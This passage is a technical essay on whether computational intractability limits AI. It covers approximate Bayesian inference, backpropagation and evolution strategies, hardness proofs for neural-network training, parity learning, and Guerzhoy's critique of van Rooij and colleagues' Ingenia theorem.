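In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij objected to cognitive scientists who admitted that their models were intractable but said that the brain could approximate them. Their example is finding the most probable explanation for some observations. This is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest. It is even NP-hard to find one whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, whatever the threshold between 0 and 1. The last result matters most for Simon's idea, because satisficing means finding an option that reaches a fixed threshold.

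Some defenders answer that people do not carry out these calculations and only behave as if they did. van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues reject this answer in a later paper, because if a person's behaviour matched the output of an intractable calculation on every possible input, whatever produced that behaviour would have solved the intractable problem.

Kwisthout and colleagues accept that approximate methods often run fast and work well. They argue that these methods succeed only on a restricted range of inputs for which the problem is tractable, and they recommend identifying that range. One suitable restriction is low treewidth, which roughly means that the network's connections are close to a branching tree. An algorithm can then work through the network in small overlapping clusters. A network of 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10^30 combinations of values. If clusters of four variables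 are enough, each cluster has only 16 combinations, and the whole network needs about 1,600. The answer is exact, so the savings come entirely from restricting the inputs.

Approximation can still help once the inputs are restricted. In 1997 Dagum and Luby gave a randomised method that is provably fast on networks without extreme probabilities, provided the evidence concerns only a few variables. Kwisthout (2015) found that a randomised method can sometimes identify the most probable explanation even when the treewidth is high, if that explanation is much more probable than the alternatives. For example, if a program can quickly draw explanations at random in proportion to their probabilities, an explanation with a probability of 70 per cent will make up a majority of 25 draws about 98 per cent of the time. So restricting the inputs is necessary, but the restrictions that make approximation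 feasible can differ from those that make exact answers feasible.

### How much the good-enough view must concede

Defenders of the good-enough view must concede that a problem does not always become tractable when exact answers are no longer necessary. MAX-3SAT, clique and Bayesian inference are counterexamples, and lowering the standard to a fixed threshold does not always help. But the defenders' argument is about the problems that actually arise, which already restricts the inputs. Kwisthout and colleagues also describe restricting the inputs as a way to make problems tractable, and state that they are not arguing that Bayesian models cannot be made tractable.

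They do mean that anyone who uses such a model to explain the mind has to say which networks people can handle. A theory that people find the most probable explanation in every possible network would credit them with an impossible ability. Engineers can often do without such an account. Helsgaun's program found the best tour of the Korean bars although no theorem guaranteed that it would. Repeated success on varied real problems is evidence that those problems are easier than the worst case, even if nobody can say exactly what makes them easier. This evidence is weaker than a proof, because the next problem may be of a different kind.

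People fail on hard instances too, and even on some short calculations. Many neglect how rare an illness is when they interpret a positive test result. A machine therefore does not need to perform reliable inference in arbitrary networks to match people. An inapproximability proof, like any other NP-hardness proof, does not show that the problems people solve are hard.

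## Why backpropagation is not exhaustive search, and when it fails

The sceptical argument applies to training as well as blind search, and training a neural network exactly is NP-hard too. Yet engineers routinely train networks with hundreds of billions of weights (parameters). They can do this because backpropagation needs so little computation to find all the slopes.

### Backpropagation by hand

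A network with two weights can show the method. It multiplies its input by w₁, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and then multiplies by w₂. Suppose w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 3, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 5. The first multiplication gives 0.5 × 2 = 1. This is positive, so it is unchanged, and the output is 3 × 1 = 3. That is 2 too low, so the squared error is 4.

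The backward pass starts at the output and works out how fast the squared error changes with each number in the calculation:

- For the output, the slope is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4.
- The network multiplies w₂ by the middle value, 1, so the slope for w₂ is −4 × 1 = −4.
- The network multiplies the middle value by w₂, so the slope for the middle value is −4 × 3 = −12.
- The network multiplies w₁ by the input, 2, so the slope for w₁ is −12 × 2 = −24.

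We can check the last slope by running the network again with w₁ raised by 0.01, to 0.51. The squared error should fall by about 0.24, and it falls from 4 to 3.76. Gradient descent then changes both weights together. If it moves each by a hundredth of its slope, w₁ becomes 0.74 and w₂ becomes 3.04, which raises the output to 4.50 and lowers the squared error to 0.25.

Backpropagation takes little computation because it reuses its results. If 1,000 inputs fed the same middle value, a computer would calculate the −12 once and multiply it by each input to get the slopes of all 1,000 weights.

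### What a gradient costs

In 1983 Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved a general version of this. For any calculation made of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, a computer can find the slopes for all the inputs, however many there are, with at most about five times as many operations as the calculation itself. Engineers call this the cheap-gradient principle. In a large neural network the factor is about three, because each weight takes part in one multiplication on the way forward and two on the way back. In the example, the backward pass multiplied by the middle value to find the slope for w₂, and then multiplied by w₂ to carry the slope further back.

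The obvious alternative to backpropagation is to change one weight slightly, run the network again, measure how the error changes, and repeat this for every weight. A model with 10^12 weights would need 10^12 extra runs for a single step of gradient descent. If each run took a thousandth of a second, the step would take about 32 years, whereas backpropagation would take about three thousandths of a second. Even this slow method is not exhaustive search, because it tests each weight separately instead of trying every combination of weight values.

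Backpropagation needs more memory than running the network, because it has to keep the middle values for the backward pass. It can also produce slopes too small to use. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) lists this problem, called vanishing gradients, among the mathematical obstacles that held back early neural networks. The backward pass multiplies the slope by a new factor at every layer. Many early networks used an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than 1/4, so after 20 layers those factors alone can shrink the result to less than a trillionth of its original size. Engineers largely solved this with functions like the one in the example, whose slope is 1 for positive numbers, with better starting weights, and with shortcuts that carry numbers past a layer unchanged.

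### Training with random perturbations

An evolution strategy trains a network without calculating slopes. At each step it makes copies of the network, adds small random numbers to each copy's weights, and scores the copies on the task. It then moves the original weights by a weighted average of these random changes. Changes that led to above-average scores count positively, and those with below-average scores count negatively.

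Earlier work typically used thousands of copies per step for networks with at most a few million weights, and many researchers assumed that training billions of weights this way was infeasible. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used only 30 copies to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion weights. Fine-tuning means training an already capable model further for a particular task, in this case Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target.

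Across seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points. Standard reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and uses backpropagation to adjust it, raised accuracy by 17.9 to 21.4 points. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used the same settings for all the evolution runs, so the comparison did not favour their method. However, the comparison covered only one kind of puzzle.

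This result looks impossible because a random change to billions of weights points almost exactly at right angles to the direction of improvement. *Hyper-ES* (2026) therefore argues that a practical number of random changes can hardly find a good direction, and that the irrelevant movements accumulate like a random walk. It proposes searching only among combinations of a few directions already known to reduce the error.

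*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) accepts the geometry but explains why the method works anyway. Suppose a random number of typical size 1 is added to each of a model's d weights. The part of this change along the gradient also has a typical size of 1, while the irrelevant part has a length of about √d, or about 84,000 for 7 billion weights.

We then average over N copies. If u is the useful part of a copy's change, the copy's score is above or below average roughly in proportion to u, so it contributes about u × u to the useful movement. This is never negative and averages 1 however many copies there are. The irrelevant parts point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, leaving a length of about √(d/N). With 30 copies of the 7-billion-weight model, the network still moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit of useful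 movement.

The irrelevant movement does little harm if the score hardly changes in those directions. In Dailey and colleagues' model, the expected loss from this movement is proportional to the total curvature of the score divided by N, the number of copies. Curvature measures how sharply the score falls away from a straight slope. Greater curvature therefore requires more copies, but the number of weights matters only if it adds to the curvature. On a Sudoku task, the improvement per step stopped rising at about 30 copies.

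Other evidence also suggests that fine-tuning depends on few directions. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a few combinations of the weights could be as effective as adjusting every weight. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains the success of small populations in a similar way, and *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a model that learned mathematical reasoning tasks by updating only 13 parameters.

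Dailey and colleagues also found that the original network could keep improving when all 30 copies scored worse than it did. Random changes to billions of weights all have almost the same length, so they do roughly the same damage. The differences between the scores still show which changes were partly in the right direction. Smaller changes produced more copies that beat the original, but training went worse because small irregularities in the score hid these differences. When Dailey and colleagues followed only the best copy's change, scaled down to a normal step, the network improved less than with the average. So an evolution strategy can work without finding a better network among its candidates, which no form of guess-and-check can do.

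All of this depends on starting from a good model, and backpropagation produced those models. Training from scratch takes much more computation. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from random weights with up to 1,048,576 copies per step. The model predicted text slightly better than a similar-sized network of a different design trained with backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. But training it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours (hours of work by the chips that train AI), and with only two copies per step it did far worse.

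Sarkar and colleagues also proved that an evolution strategy's average update approaches the true gradient as the number of weights, d, grows. The proof requires the random changes to shrink faster than 1/√d, and the score to be smooth near the current weights and not grow too fast further away. It concerns an average over infinitely many copies, so it does not show that 30 are enough, but it does show that the method succeeds by estimating the slope that backpropagation calculates exactly.

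### Proofs that training is hard

Following a gradient does not guarantee a good network, even when the gradient takes little compute to calculate. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, from the late 1980s, Blum and Rivest studied a network that takes n inputs, each 0 or 1. Two middle nodes each compute a weighted sum of the inputs and output whether it passes a threshold, and a third node does the same with their outputs. Blum and Rivest showed that deciding whether any weights classify every training example correctly is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP.

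The proof in the original paper is a reduction from set splitting, not from 3-dimensional matching, as Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar describe it. In set splitting, people who belong to overlapping groups must be divided into two teams so that no group is entirely on one team. Blum and Rivest's example has three people and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. One solution puts 1 and 3 on the first team and 2 on the second.

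The reduction turns people and groups into training examples with one input per person:

| Example | What it stands for | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | Nobody | Yes |
| 100, 010, 001 | Each person alone | No |
| 110, 011 | Each group | Yes |

Suppose the output node outputs yes only if neither middle node rejects the example. Each person's example then has to be rejected by at least one middle node, and the people whose examples a node rejects form its team. If a node accepts 000 but rejects the example of each member of a group, it must also reject the group's example, because each member alone pushes the total past the threshold and together they push it further. But the correct output for the group's example is yes, so no group can be entirely on one team. Any weights that fit the examples therefore give a valid division.

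The reverse also works. For the first team, the weights −1, 3 and −1 with a rejection threshold of −½ reject persons 1 and 3 and accept everything else. With the same threshold, the weights 3, −1 and 3 reject person 2 and accept everything else. Blum and Rivest added three more inputs and six more examples to rule out the other ways the output node could combine the two answers.

Blum and Rivest report an earlier proof by Stephen Judd that training is still NP-complete if the network only has to get two thirds of its examples right, though his proof used large, irregular networks. In *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995) extended the hardness result to a three-node network with a continuous function in place of the threshold. They also observed that training a fixed network design takes only polynomial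 time if the number of inputs stays constant.

Later proofs place some exact training problems in a class that is probably even harder. Mikkel Abrahamsen, Linda Kleist and Tillmann Miltzow showed in 2021 that training can be complete for the existential theory of the reals. The standard problem in this class is to decide whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities, such as x² = 2 and x > 0, has a solution in real numbers. Daniel Bertschinger and colleagues extended the result to ordinary fully connected networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer whose size can grow.

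Every NP problem reduces to this class, but some of its problems may lie outside NP, because a solution may have no short exact description. Some training sets that contain only rational numbers require irrational weights to reach the lowest possible error. An engineer who accepts an error slightly above the lowest does not need those exact weights, so this extra difficulty matters little in practical training.

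Cryptography provides a stronger kind of hardness. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant considered codes in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. A learner can therefore produce as many labelled examples as it needs by encrypting 0s and 1s. If it could then predict the hidden bit in new messages noticeably better than chance, it would break the code. Yet a modest network with the secret key built into its weights can decrypt the messages.

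So if such codes are secure, there are functions that small networks can compute but no efficient method can learn from examples. In 2006 Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov proved the same for networks with a single hidden layer, using codes based on a different mathematical problem. A larger network does not help, because the proof covers every efficient learner, whatever kind of program it produces.

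These proofs show that no training method can learn everything that a network can compute. They do not identify any human ability that training cannot produce. Designers choose codes whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, whereas speech, images and physical events are full of regularities.

### Why large networks train anyway

Blum and Rivest noticed that they could make the training problem easier by adding inputs and weights. In one version of their network, the output node is on when exactly one of the two middle nodes is, and finding the network's weights is also NP-complete if inputs can have three values. But if the engineer adds the product of every pair of inputs as an extra input, a single node can classify any examples that the three-node network could, and standard methods find its weights in polynomial time. This works because the answer depends on whether two weighted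 sums have opposite signs, which is given by the sign of their product, and that product contains no terms more complicated than products of two inputs.

The same is true of large networks in general. With m distinct training examples and a hidden layer of m units, an engineer could fix the first layer's weights at random. If the hidden units use a suitable curved or kinked function, their responses almost certainly differ enough that some choice of the m output weights fits every example exactly. Finding those weights means solving m linear equations with m unknowns, which takes about m³ operations, or about 10^14 for 50,000 examples. Blum and Rivest's problem is hard because it allows only two hidden units.

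In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs with random ones, and standard networks still learned the label of every training image. On new images they did no better than guessing, because the labels had no relation to what the images showed. A large enough network can reach a low training error even when the labels are random, but success on new data also requires a suitable inductive bias.

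Theorists have proved that gradient descent reaches zero training error in very wide networks. Their main tool is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. In a very wide layer, so many weights contribute to the output that each needs to move only slightly to correct an error. The slope of the output with respect to each weight therefore stays nearly constant during training, and the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. The squared error of such a function has no local minima above its lowest point, so gradient descent has no valley to get stuck in.

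The improvement at each step follows a simple rule. Let e be the list of the network's errors on the training examples, and let K be a table showing how much a step that corrects one example changes the output for another. A step of size η changes the errors from e to about

(I − ηK) e

where I leaves the list unchanged. If K has a smallest eigenvalue λ above zero, meaning that every possible pattern of errors produces some correction, each step with a small enough η shrinks the total error by at least a factor of 1 − ηλ. The errors therefore fall exponentially fast.

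The proofs assume very wide layers, random starting weights of the right size, small steps, and training inputs that are not too similar. A 2018 proof by Simon Du and colleagues requires the number of hidden units to grow with the sixth power of the number of examples, which means about 10^18 units for 1,000 examples, before counting constant factors. Later proofs need far fewer. Sarkar and colleagues cite results that the relevant curvature shrinks as networks get wider, which supports the straight-line approximation for large networks generally. But many networks in practice change their internal workings considerably during training, and often perform better as a result, so the approximation does not fully describe them.

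The convergence proofs also do not guarantee that a network with zero training error will work on new data. They refute the claim that gradient descent must get stuck, but showing that it can learn a useful ability still requires experiments or further assumptions about the data.

### Parity, where the slope disappears

Gradient descent can fail even on a problem that is easy to solve. Suppose that each example is a list of n random bits, and the correct output is the parity of the bits in k secret positions, meaning whether the number of 1s there is odd or even. If k is ten, a network that has found nine of the positions predicts no more accurately than one that has found none, because the tenth bit reverses the correct answer half the time. The lock with 400 switches likewise gave no sign of progress when only some of the switches were right.

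This deprives the gradient of almost all its information. The true answer affects the slope for a weight only through its correlation with the way that weight changes the output. The parities of different sets of positions have no correlation with one another. For any fixed pattern of change with an average square of 1, the squared correlations with all possible parities therefore add up to at most 1. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k positions from n, so the average squared correlation is at most 1/C(n, k), and the typical signal is at most

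1/√C(n, k)

For 10 secret positions among 100, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 possible choices, and the signal is about 2 parts in 10 million. Averaging over m random examples leaves a sampling error of about 1/√m, so detecting the signal would take about 17 trillion examples. The signal shrinks roughly as n^(−k/2) when k is small and fixed, and exponentially, roughly as 2^(−n/2), when k is half of n. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah used this kind of argument to explain why networks failed to learn parity in their experiments.

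Gradient descent can still learn the parity of k positions out of n when k is small. Boaz Barak and colleagues found in 2022 that ordinary networks needed a number of steps that grew roughly as n to a power set by k. This is close to the best such a method can do, but it soon becomes infeasible as k rises. The error stayed flat for much of the training and then fell suddenly.

Another algorithm solves the problem almost immediately. Each example gives a linear equation whose unknowns are whether each position is secret, and the arithmetic only has to track whether numbers are odd or even. Slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough for 100 positions, and a computer can solve the equations in about a million steps. If some of the labels are wrong, the equations contradict each other. Nobody knows a fast method for that version of the problem, and cryptographers have built codes that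 rely on its difficulty.

Showing the network intermediate steps removes the difficulty. A teacher who knows the ten positions can first give the parity of two of the secret bits, then combine that result with a third bit, and so on for nine steps. At each step the network only has to find the right pair, out of about 5,000, among the 100 bits and the results so far. The signal rises to about 1 part in 70. The nine steps together involve about 48,000 pairs, compared with 17 trillion possible sets of ten bits.

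Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that a network can learn parity in polynomial time if its training data include the intermediate steps, even where it could not learn from the final answers alone. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2024 that a simple transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update if it sees the correct earlier steps while learning each new one. Writing down a chain of thought therefore affects what a model can learn as well as what it can compute.

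The teacher in these proofs has to know the secret positions, so the intermediate steps supply information that is too hard to extract from the final answers. This may matter for language models, because textbooks, proofs and computer programs contain many worked steps. A skill that people learn with no partial success along the way, and that nobody has explained in steps, would be a better candidate for one that training cannot reach. Sceptics would have to find such a skill and show that it has the structure of parity.

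### Data that a generator can label

Training can also fail because the examples do not represent the task. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, studied programs that generate examples of an NP-hard problem together with their correct answers. They proved that if such a program runs in polynomial time, it can produce only some of the problem's instances, and deciding those instances is not NP-hard.

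The proof uses the generator's random choices as evidence. Suppose a program generates SAT formulas, each labelled as satisfiable or not. Anyone who doubts that a formula is unsatisfiable can run the program again with the same random choices and see it produce the same formula and label. The list of choices is thus a short proof that no assignment works. If the program could produce every unsatisfiable formula, all of them would have short proofs, and most experts believe that some do not. (In the language of complexity theory, they believe that NP is not equal to coNP.)

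Yehuda and colleagues tested what this bias might do in practice. They trained networks to decide whether the results of one database query always include those of another, which is an NP-complete problem. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover, which can be very slow, then altered each pair in 99 ways that preserved the answer. After training on 15 million examples, the networks scored 94.2 per cent on new examples from the same process.

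The networks scored worse on all 537 million pairs of one small size, where always answering "no" would have been right more than 90 per cent of the time, and their accuracy was lower still on a balanced set of larger queries. They had learned to exploit something about the generator. The theorem did not guarantee this result, because a generator can miss some examples without making a learner wrong about the rest, and the new sets also differed from the training data in size. But the experiment shows that testing a model on data from the same source as its training data can overstate its ability.

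In the worst case, the generated examples can be trivial. Yehuda and colleagues constructed an NP-hard problem for which the first bit of almost any long example produced by a fast generator reveals the answer. But problems that are easier than NP-hard can still be hard. For example, a program can multiply two large random primes and label the product with a fact about the smaller one, such as whether it is below a certain number. The program can label the product correctly because it chose the primes, but as far as anybody knows, anyone else would have to factor the product.

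Yehuda and colleagues state other limits of their theorem. It concerns the examples, not what networks can learn from better ones, and it does not apply to methods that need no labelled answers, such as reinforcement learning. An application may also need only the easier part of a problem. For example, one way of matching distorted images is NP-complete in general, yet machine learning recognises images very well. Examples of human work are biased too, because people can record only the solutions that they or their tools found. This bias is a serious handicap for a system meant to solve arbitrary NP-hard problems, but a much smaller one for a system that only has to match people.

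## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

The proofs based on codes show that some functions are unlearnable, but those functions have little to do with people. Van Rooij and colleagues claim a result much closer to the sceptics' conclusion. They take their Ingenia Theorem, named after an imaginary engineer, to show that no feasible method can learn from examples to behave even roughly as people do.

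### Dr. Ingenia's task

Dr. Ingenia, a hypothetical engineer, is trying to build a human-like AI by machine learning, under better conditions than real engineers have. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia can keep drawing more of them. Ingenia can also use any learning method at no cost, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Real engineers mostly have to use internet text that has lost much of its context.

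Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so at least one program, the one that produced the data, behaves as people do. They reason that if Ingenia's task is infeasible, real engineers' messier task must be at least as hard.

The formal version of the task, AI-by-Learning, uses these symbols:

- n is the length of a situation s, in bits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might display in situation s.
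- D is the distribution that the examples come from. It determines how often each pair of situation and behaviour turns up.
- K is the greatest length the program may have, which represents the memory Ingenia can afford.
- A is the program that the learning method produces, and A(s) is its behaviour in situation s.

The program passes if

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat that rate. The learning method only has to produce a passing program with a probability of at least δ(n).

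Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, but they must be non-negligible, meaning that for some fixed power d they are at least 1/n^d once n is large enough. If d is 2 and situations are 1,000 bits long, a margin of one in a million is enough. If two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 25 per cent of the time, so the program would pass with 25.0001 per cent.

### Pattern or noise

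The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues describe as somewhat unnatural and not specially connected to human cognition. The solver can draw examples from a distribution of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. The solver also gets a number k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

1. Some fast program of length at most k predicts y from x every time.
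2. No program of length at most k, fast or slow, predicts y correctly with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The problem is to decide which of the two cases holds. The last term in the second case shrinks faster than any non-negligible margin as n grows. If c is 1/2 and n is 10,000, that term is 1/2^100, or about 10^-30, so no program within the length limit does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

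Perfect prediction and pure chance are sometimes easy to tell apart. If y always equals the first bit of x, a few dozen examples make the rule obvious. But a short program can also produce labels that look random, as encryption does, and then examples of the two cases look alike. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. Like other results of this kind, it depends on an unproven but widely held belief, here that no fast randomised method can solve NP-hard problems.

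### From one problem to the other

Suppose Ingenia had a method M that solved AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. The following procedure would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and the matching y as the human-like behaviour. There are only two possible behaviours, so the success rate of random choice is one half. Set K equal to k.
2. Run M on examples from the distribution to get a program A.
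3. Draw new examples and count how often A is right.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, it fits within the limit K, so each run of M produces a passing program with probability at least δ(n). If δ(n) is 1/100, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If no program of length k can beat chance, M cannot produce one that does.

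Each program must be tested on enough new examples that chance is unlikely to change the result. With 250,000 examples per program, the typical error in the score is a tenth of a percentage point, small enough to tell 51 per cent from 50. The numbers of runs and test examples grow polynomially with n, so the whole procedure is fast. If M existed, it would give a fast randomised method for an intractable problem, so M cannot exist.

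### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that every AI system engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They argue that engineers work in limited time, so their systems cannot have solved AI-by-Learning. The systems may seem human-like in casual use, but van Rooij and colleagues expect that they will go wrong in exponentially many situations and that rigorous tests will expose the difference.

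They apply the same conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each of these can deal with an unlimited range of situations. Building a mind piece by piece would not help either, because if making the pieces and joining them were both feasible, making the whole would be feasible too.

They also argue that AGI is not inevitable. They argue that anyone who claims a search is bound to succeed needs a procedure that provably finds its target in a realistic time, and that their theorem rules out such a procedure. Much of their concern is with their own field, where they reject what they call makeism, the belief that scientists can build cognition in a computer and that doing so is enough to explain it.

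Some of these conclusions would not follow even if AI-by-Learning were as hard as the theorem states. A method that fails on some distributions can succeed on others, so engineers could build a human-like system without solving the general problem. A system can also be good despite errors in exponentially many situations. There are 2^1000 situations that can be described in 1,000 bits, and a program that is wrong in one of every billion of them is wrong in about 2^970.

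The pass mark also describes what happens as situations get longer without limit, so no test at a single length can show that a system falls below it. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved that machine learning will succeed, and Guerzhoy agrees. Without a proof, nobody can claim that success is certain, but a forecast can still rest on good evidence.

Van Rooij and her colleague Olivia Guest have stated the theorem with varying degrees of caution. Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch studies, reports a talk in which van Rooij presented learning a model of human cognition as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That qualification matters because engineers do make such assumptions. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, quotes Guest as saying that there will never be enough computing power, because natural resources would run out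 long before anyone got close.

In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest predicted that the Sun would die out before machine learning created AGI. The theorem cannot support a comparison with the Sun's lifetime because it does not give the number of steps for situations of any particular length.

### One distribution or all of them

Guerzhoy argues that the proof's main flaw is a change in the meaning of the symbol D. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human behaviour in various situations. In the reduction, D comes from Perfect-vs-Chance and can be any distribution from which a fast program can draw examples. Van Rooij and colleagues' appendix requires M to learn "regardless of the distribution".

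A method for learning human behaviour would not have to meet that requirement. It could succeed on data about people and fail on the distributions in the reduction, in which case the procedure for Perfect-vs-Chance would not work. Ingenia could not even benefit from knowing something about people, because any such knowledge built into M would be useless on distributions unrelated to people.

This also undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the real difficulty. Perfect data and a low pass mark make Ingenia's task easier than an engineer's, but having to learn from every possible distribution makes it harder. Guerzhoy points out that van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that the task is easier overall.

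To show that something must be wrong with the proof, he replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each pair is now a photograph and its label, and nothing else changes, because the proof uses no facts about people. The proof would therefore show that learning to classify ImageNet photographs is intractable, but a convolutional network learned to do this well in 2012.

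Guerzhoy gives a simpler example, deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. A program only has to add up the brightness values and divide, yet the same substitution would make even this task intractable to learn. Because images can be any size, this example avoids the possible objection that ImageNet is a fixed collection, whereas human situations can be of any length.

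### Photographs with secret labels

The same learner can succeed or fail on the same images, depending on how they are labeled. Suppose an engineer trains a convolutional network on photographs of cats and dogs, using one of three kinds of label. The first kind names the animal. The second is the first output bit of a keyed hash function, a short program that combines a file with a secret key and returns bits that look random to anyone without the key. The third is decided by a new coin toss each time a photograph comes up.

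| Labels | Does a short program predict them? | How the trained network does on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | Yes, nearly always | Far better than chance |
| First bit of the keyed hash | Yes, perfectly | About 50 per cent |
| Coin tosses | No | About 50 per cent |

To solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a learner has to tell the hash from the coin tosses. The network cannot do this, and if the hash function is secure, no other feasible learner can either. So the network does not solve AI-by-Learning as the proof uses the term, though it may still be able to recognise a cat.

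The sceptics therefore have to show that human behaviour is more like the hash than like the cats and dogs. Van Rooij and colleagues offer no argument for this. They describe human thought as unlimited in range, but a task with unlimited range can still follow a simple pattern, as judging the brightness of images does.

### Three barriers to a repair

Guerzhoy leaves open whether someone could repair the proof, but he sees three barriers.

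A repaired proof first needs a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. The existing proof does require that a fast program be able to draw examples from D, a restriction that van Rooij reportedly considers important. But this restriction allows the photographs with hashed labels, as well as distributions in which "people" answer every question with strings of symbols that no human would produce. Real behaviour has much more structure. For example, records of human chess moves largely obey the rules of chess.

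The existing definition also works poorly for real conversation. A person might say "I don't know" in reply to almost any question. A program that always gave this answer would count as human-like nearly every time, while a random string of letters almost never would. A one-line program could therefore pass without any learning. Van Rooij and colleagues could exclude it with a stricter standard, but they would then have to specify that standard and prove the theorem again.

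A sceptic might instead look for an unlearnable part of human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues hold that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable. If so, the data could include people working out hash functions. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. People have limited working memory, so they write down intermediate steps. Seeing those steps may make a learner's task much easier, as it does with parity.

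Leaving the steps out can make the problem hard but also artificial. For example, a one-time pad encrypts a message with a random key of the same length. Nobody can predict the encrypted message without the key, so a learner that fails to predict it is no less human-like. Guerzhoy adds that computer code probably already exists for the complicated algorithms people are known to carry out, and that a learner could find it in its training data.

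The low pass mark is another problem for this repair. Suppose a tenth of all situations called for behaviour as unpredictable as a hash. A program that beat chance by 5 percentage points in the other nine tenths would still beat it by 4.5 points overall, and would pass. An unlearnable part matters only if the sceptic restricts the problem to that part or demands much better performance. Guerzhoy also requires the part to be interesting in its own right.

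The remaining barrier is inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some solutions over others. The existing proof covers learners with every possible bias, but only because it requires them to succeed on every distribution. A proof about human behaviour would have to show that no bias suits that behaviour. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find such a bias, but nobody has proved that none exists.

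Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program behaves as people do. Given that, a theorem about one fixed distribution D cannot show that learning is intractable. A "learning method" that ignores the data and prints that program would pass, and it would be fast. We do not know which program to print, but a problem is tractable in complexity theory if a fast method exists, even if nobody knows it. To show intractability, the sceptics need a family of distributions, such as the behaviour of every population of people that might have existed. The family must be varied enough to make learning hard, yet every distribution in it must be recognisably human.

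### What the theorem proves

If Hirahara's result is as van Rooij and colleagues state it, and no fast randomised method solves NP-hard problems, the theorem shows that no fast learner can succeed for every distribution that a fast program can sample and every limit on program length. Success here means finding a program within the limit that beats chance whenever a perfect one exists. This refutes the view that a powerful enough learning method needs no assumptions about its data. Guerzhoy regards the general point, that some functions are easy to compute but not learnable, as well known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

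The proof depends on the limit on program length. In the second case of Perfect-vs-Chance, no program of length k beats chance, but a longer one might. A learner that could exceed the limit might succeed in both cases, so its success would not show which case held. The proof therefore does not cover an engineer who can use a much longer program than the task requires. Similarly, extra units made Blum and Rivest's training problem easier. The proofs based on codes cover learners that produce programs of any length, but they depend on the codes being secure.

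Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. His rebuttal first circulated in 2024, and *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) lists it as a 2026 article in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper. In *Taxonomizing Arguments*, he sorts arguments against language models by whether they hold that human-level language is impossible to compute, too slow to compute, infeasible to learn, beyond what the models can represent, or not a computation at all. Many are about learning, even when they seem to be about something else. He credits van Rooij and colleagues with stating their argument precisely enough for others to find the flaw.

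In the same paper, Guerzhoy also challenges the sceptics more generally. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable for any physical process, he argues, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He finds it easier to doubt that P differs from NP than to believe in such an event. But his own rebuttal suggests a third possibility, that the general problem may be intractable even though the particular one solved on Earth was not.

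## What evolution shows about the difficulty of intelligence

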